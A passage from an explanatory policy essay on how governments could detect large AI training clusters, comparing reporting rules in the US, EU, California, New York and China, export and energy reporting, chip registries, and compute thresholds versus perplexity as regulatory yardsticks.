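A search also produces false alarms. If investigators screen 10,000 candidate sites and a signal wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones, they get about 100 false leads. Even if the signal flags the one secret cluster, each lead has only about a 1% chance of being right.

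Using four signals makes this worse if investigators follow up every alert. The next table continues the illustration, with four independent signals that each have a 50% chance of detecting the cluster and a 1% false-alarm rate:

| Signals needed before investigating | Chance of finding the cluster | False leads among 10,000 sites |
|---|---|---|
| Any one | 94% | about 390 |
| At least two | 69% | about 6 |
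| At least three | 31% | fewer than 1 |
| All four | 6% | fewer than 1 |

Requiring two signals removes nearly all false leads but raises the chance of missing the cluster from 6% to 31%. In practice, false alarms are also linked. A smelter that uses a suspicious amount of electricity also gives off a suspicious amount of heat, so it may trigger both signals.

The false-alarm rate can be very uncertain. Parshall tested a simple screen that flags buildings whose electricity use stays close to its peak day and night, as a training cluster's would. It flagged 6 of 796 buildings with real meter data, or 0.8%, but only 0.002% of buildings in a model meant to represent American commercial buildings. Across the roughly 492,000 buildings of the relevant size in the model, the first rate would produce about 3,700 false leads and the second about 8.

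A government could check either number of leads at home, but even 100 might be too many to check abroad. The nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow that Baker reviewed allowed between 10 and 28 inspections a year. At 28 a year, 100 inspections would take more than three and a half years.

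## What must developers and data-centre owners report, and what does that leave out?

The main AI laws in the United States, the EU and China don't require the owner of a large cluster to report it, although governments can order companies to disclose what outsiders have to estimate. Most of the duties in these laws fall on model developers, and in the American states and the EU those duties depend on a training-compute threshold. The one American measure aimed at clusters lost its legal basis in January 2025. The thresholds also cover less than their drafters expected, since most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train.

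A regulator enforcing a threshold has to trust developers to come forward. If a company trains a large model and tells nobody, the natural check is to find out who had enough chips, but public data is too incomplete to show this. The TOP500 covers about 1% of the world's AI capacity and Epoch AI's database covers 46%, and neither shows what the chips were used for. A useful report would identify the machine, its user and the training run. If the report were confidential, it would help the regulator but leave journalists and other governments no better informed.

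### The American order of 2023

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) came close to covering all three. It told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and total computing power. Developers of the most capable models had to report their current and planned training, their safety test results, who held the finished model's parameters, and how they protected those parameters.

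Until Commerce wrote its own definitions, the order set these limits:

- **Models:** more than 10²⁶ operations in training, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA.
- **Clusters:** machines in a single data centre, on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical peak of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training.

The cluster limit is flawed because the order doesn't specify a numerical precision. Reaching the limit of 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits, but half as many at 8 bits. Colossus 1 opened with about 100,000 H100s, so it would have been just under the limit at 16 bits and at almost twice the limit at 8 bits. El Capitan would have fallen just short even at 8 bits, with roughly 9×10¹⁹ operations per second.

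A cluster at the limit, measured at 16-bit precision, could do 10²⁶ operations in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Microsoft's Eagle, which is far below the limit, would need about 200 days. A developer could therefore train a reportable model on a cluster that did not have to be reported, but it would still have had to report the training.

The order would also have required American cloud providers to tell Commerce when a foreign customer rented their chips to train a large model, and to demand similar reports from foreign resellers of their services. Providers had no equivalent duty to report American customers, so Commerce could learn about those customers' training runs only from the developers' own reports.

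### What became of the rule

On 26 January 2024, Commerce sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as likely developers. That September it proposed regular reports in a draft rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have notified the department every quarter of any training run above 10²⁶ operations or any new cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, including those planned for the six months after the notice was due. They would then have had 30 days to answer questions from Commerce. A company with nothing more to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop.

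The draft tightened the definition of a cluster in some ways, though it still didn't specify a numerical precision. It counted a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations, and it excluded the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations that skip zeros. It also raised the network-speed threshold to 300 gigabits a second and dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data centre, which might have brought in linked buildings.

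It also required less information about clusters than the order behind it. Commerce had to ask about four topics, all concerning models: training activities, ownership of the parameters, test results, and other safety matters. It didn't have to ask where a cluster was located, though it could add questions. The answers would have been confidential by law, so the public would have learned nothing about individual machines.

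Commerce thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the limits at the time. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, listed the rule as still a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the instruction to collect the reports.

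### Federal policy since then

Trump's order on frontier AI, signed on 2 June 2026, sorts models by what they can do rather than by compute. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), security agencies use classified tests to decide whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers are then asked to give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

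Under that arrangement, the government learns about a finished model if the developer chooses to take part. The arrangement doesn't reveal the cluster, and it comes too late to expose a training run in progress. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if large developers decline to take part or if the definition of a covered model is too narrow.

Congress could make some of this compulsory. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluations of certain models before deployment, and a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, outlines transparency rules and security tests for frontier models. As the Congressional Research Service describes them, both proposals focus on examining models, so neither would give a regulator a list of machines.

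### European, state and Chinese law

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, comes closest to revealing a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan their chip use in advance, so the notice can arrive while the model is still training. A cluster of 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days.

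Developers must also keep technical documentation that includes the training compute, training time and energy used, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public gets only a list of the models in the systemic-risk class. These duties do not require developers to name the data centre they used, so an official who doubted the compute figure would not know which machine to check it against.

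California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, has a threshold ten times higher. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. They must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, and regularly send it summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The summaries can reveal an unreleased model to the state, which most other laws don't do. But developers don't have to report how much compute they used or where.

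New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's law and adds little that would help locate clusters. It shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public. Providers whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms, and the authorities publish the names of registered services. The rules focus on training data and the service's output. A company that trained a model for its own use wouldn't have to register it under these rules, however many chips it used.

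### Export rules

A company applying for an American export licence names the chips, the buyer and the destination, so the Commerce Department learns where a machine is likely to be built. But it learns this at the time of sale, and smugglers have shown how quickly chips can be moved afterwards.

Commerce considered extending the licences to the whole world, which would have given it a record of nearly every large foreign purchase of American AI chips. Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026) reports that Commerce withdrew the draft on 13 March 2026. An official described the draft as preliminary. btw.media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls* reports that a separate rule to secure chip exports was still on the government's agenda after that, but this only means that officials plan to write one.

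The White House's AI Action Plan also called for checks on where exported chips end up. One way to do this is to have a chip reply to a signal from a server at a known place and time the answer. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, which gives a limit on the distance:

**maximum distance = 200,000 km/s × round-trip time ÷ 2**

A reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip less than 1,000 kilometres from the server. That is enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia isn't in Beijing, but not which building it is in or what it is computing.

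### Energy reporting

Reports required under energy law can reveal machines that don't have to be reported under AI law. The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power to report every year to a European database. That much power can run about 340 H100s, a tiny fraction of the American order's reporting threshold for clusters. The reports include the site's location, owner, operator, installed IT power and energy use.

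Officials in Europe get these figures directly, whereas Epoch AI works them out from cooling fans. But the public database shows only totals for each country and for the EU, and centres used exclusively for defence are exempt. The reports also cover data centres of every kind without identifying the AI chips inside or the tenants, so a bank's server hall and a training cluster of the same power look much alike. Most of the largest AI sites are in the United States, where the European rules don't apply.

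A similar American attempt failed in 2024. The Energy Information Administration used an emergency procedure to order cryptocurrency miners to report their electricity use. A mining company and an industry group sued, and within weeks the agency dropped the survey and agreed to destroy the answers it had received. The case shows how easily a hurried survey can fail, but not that a data-centre survey would be unlawful, because the dispute was about the agency's use of the emergency procedure. Without such a survey, the best official record of American sites is probably their backup generator permits, which are public.

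The table compares the main measures:

| Measure | Machine | User | Training run | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Location and capacity | Foreign cloud customers | Above 10²⁶ operations | Commerce Department |
| US order of 2026 (voluntary) | No | No | No, only the finished model | Security agencies |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Above 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission; public list of models |
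| California's SB 53 | No | No | No, only risks and incidents | State emergency office; partly public |
| China's generative AI rules | No | No | No, only public services | Regulators; public list of services |
| EU energy database | Location, owner and power | No | No | Officials; public totals |
| US export licences | Chips and destination | Buyer | No | Commerce Department |

Even a government that could read all of these reports would struggle to connect them. European officials, for example, might know that one country has a 100-megawatt data centre and that a developer has notified the Commission of a large model, but not whether the model was trained at that site.

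### Customer checks and chip registries

Cloud providers could supply the missing information about who uses a machine. Under the 2023 order, foreign resellers of American cloud services would have had to verify foreign customers' names and addresses and keep records of their means of payment, their contact details and the IP addresses they logged in from.

A provider can estimate the largest run a customer could have done from the number of chips and hours on the bill, without looking at the customer's model. A developer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days could do at most about 3×10²⁵ FLOP at 40% utilisation and 16-bit precision. If it rented the same amount from each of four providers and linked the sites, it could pass the 10²⁶ threshold without any one provider seeing more than a quarter of the run. To catch such a run, providers would have to report rentals well below the threshold,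 and one agency would have to add them up.

Customer checks don't cover companies that train on their own chips, as Google and Meta do. A registry of AI chips, like the one in Shavit's 2023 plan, would cover them. Owners would update each chip's record after a sale or a move, much as with cars. Chips already in use would be harder to register, and owners with something to hide would be the most likely to ignore a request to register them.

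A registry would have identified the owners of much of the "Other" category in Epoch AI's estimates and shown which buildings contain Google's TPUs. It would not have shown how much of that capacity DeepMind used unless the owner also reported its main users, including its own divisions.

The simplest addition to existing law would be to require a confidential report on each large cluster's location, chips and main users, and to publish the totals. The 2023 order already covered most of this. Filing the report would also be easier for a company than running the TOP500's benchmark, because it wouldn't interrupt any work.

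### Objections to reporting

The most obvious objection to reporting is that it could reveal trade secrets. Exact chip counts would help competitors, which is partly why companies stay off the TOP500. But competitors wouldn't see a confidential report, and the Federal Register notice promised legal protection for everything companies submitted. The objection is stronger against publishing data on each site, though publishing only totals would largely address it.

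Security is a more serious concern. A single government file on every large cluster would be valuable to spies and saboteurs, and the Congressional Research Service raises the same worry about the model details and cyber-threat data that agencies would collect under the 2026 order. A foreign government would learn little from a list of locations, because satellite images already show where the biggest sites are, but much more from descriptions of how a company guards its models. An agency could reduce the risk by collecting the locations and having inspectors read those descriptions at the company.

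The reporting work looks small. Commerce estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Split among 15 companies, that is about two months of one employee's time each, which is trivial for an owner of 50,000 or more AI chips. Lower limits would bring in smaller companies, for which the paperwork would be a bigger burden.

No country can require everyone in the world to report. The American draft would have covered American companies' foreign branches and anyone located in the United States, but not a Chinese company training in China. The EU covers more by regulating any developer that puts a model on its market, but not developers that keep their models off that market. National rules would still be worth having, because about three quarters of the AI capacity in Pilz and colleagues' dataset was in the United States. They would not cover a foreign government's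 secret cluster, which is a matter for agreements between states.

### Does a compute threshold still catch what matters?

In September 2024, Commerce wrote that the 10²⁶ threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use", and it expected more companies to cross it as the industry grew. But in early December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many of them far less, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Some of those models had advanced the state of the art. The figure includes reinforcement learning, as backslashN pointed out on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026).

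As worded, California's law covers a model as a frontier model only if its training took at least 10²⁶ operations. Developers don't have to publish the report required for a new frontier model if the model is below that threshold. Anthropic would still have general duties under the law if it had trained at least one model above it. The EU's lower threshold would cover any Claude model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

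backslashN called the news "really bad" for agreements that rely on monitoring compute, because clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be able to train dangerous models. In reply, another user, Vladimir Nesov, noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and Mythos, to have used more. Nesov guessed that Fable 5.0 took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP and that newer methods could match it with a third as much, which would still be around 10²⁶. These are an outsider's guesses, and Nesov had just halved an earlier estimate of the chips behind another Claude model because of the disclosure.

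The general problem doesn't depend on those numbers. Epoch AI notes that better software lets developers reach the same capability with less training compute. If each year's methods cut the requirement by a factor g, then:

**compute needed after t years = compute needed today ÷ gᵗ**

If g is 3, for example, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take 3.3×10²⁵ next year and 1.1×10²⁵ the year after. A group with 10,000 H100s would need almost ten months to train it today and a little over three months next year.

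As budgets grow, more models cross a fixed threshold, including some that are no longer remarkable. As methods improve, models with a given dangerous ability can be trained with too little compute to reach it. A regulator would raise the threshold over time to watch only the most advanced models, but would have to lower it to catch a particular danger.

Supporters reply that thresholds were only ever meant as a first filter. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that regulators should use compute to pick out the models that deserve a closer look, then use tests of those models to decide what the developer must do. Compute suits this role because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when no tests are possible, and because a compute threshold spares the thousands of companies that will never train anything large. Regulators can also adjust the number. The 2023 order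 required Commerce to update its definitions regularly, and the European Commission can amend the 10²⁵ figure.

I find the filter argument sound for notification but weak as a reason to exempt everything below the line.

 The Claude models below it were among the most capable in the world when they came out.

A reporting threshold based on cluster size should stay useful for longer than one based on the size of training runs. Final training runs use only a small share of a large developer's chips, so a company whose final runs shrink will still have very large clusters and would still have to report them. This helps only with companies that operate at that scale, not with a small group that copies their methods on 10,000 chips.

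### Measuring the model instead

In November 2026 OpenAI's leaders proposed a yardstick based on the model itself. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's measurements of perplexity and suggested that other developers use it too, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining. For each token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and:

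**perplexity = e^(average loss per token)**

Lower loss and perplexity are better. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of 2.08 and a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman built on this a week later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits" on how far AI may surpass people, and for developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary with the same title, objected that this amounts to having no limits.

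Perplexity's main advantage over compute is that it accounts for better training methods. If a developer finds a way to train an equally good model with a third of the chips, the compute figure falls but the perplexity stays the same. For this reason, a commenter from the evaluation group METR, quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), thought perplexity much better than compute alone, but doubted that it was exactly the right measure.

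Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with the company's own figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but saw drawbacks in basing a limit on it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) summarises Anthropic's argument that, because loss is measured before reinforcement learning begins, developers held at a limit would have an incentive to get more out of that later stage. They could also use the time to find better training methods. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities, and Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning.

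A developer can also get around a compute threshold by keeping a run under it and improving the model by other means. But compute leaves evidence outside the company, in chip sales, buildings and electricity use. A perplexity score comes from a test that the developer runs on a model it may never release, and the result depends on the text chosen for the test. To confirm the score, a regulator would need access to the model or a trusted evaluator inside the company.

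In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic promised evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. It also released figures on how it divides its compute. No cluster list contains these figures, but Anthropic released them voluntarily and could stop. An evaluator with the promised access could confirm the perplexity of any model the company presented. To be sure the company had no other model, the evaluator would also need a complete list of the clusters it uses.
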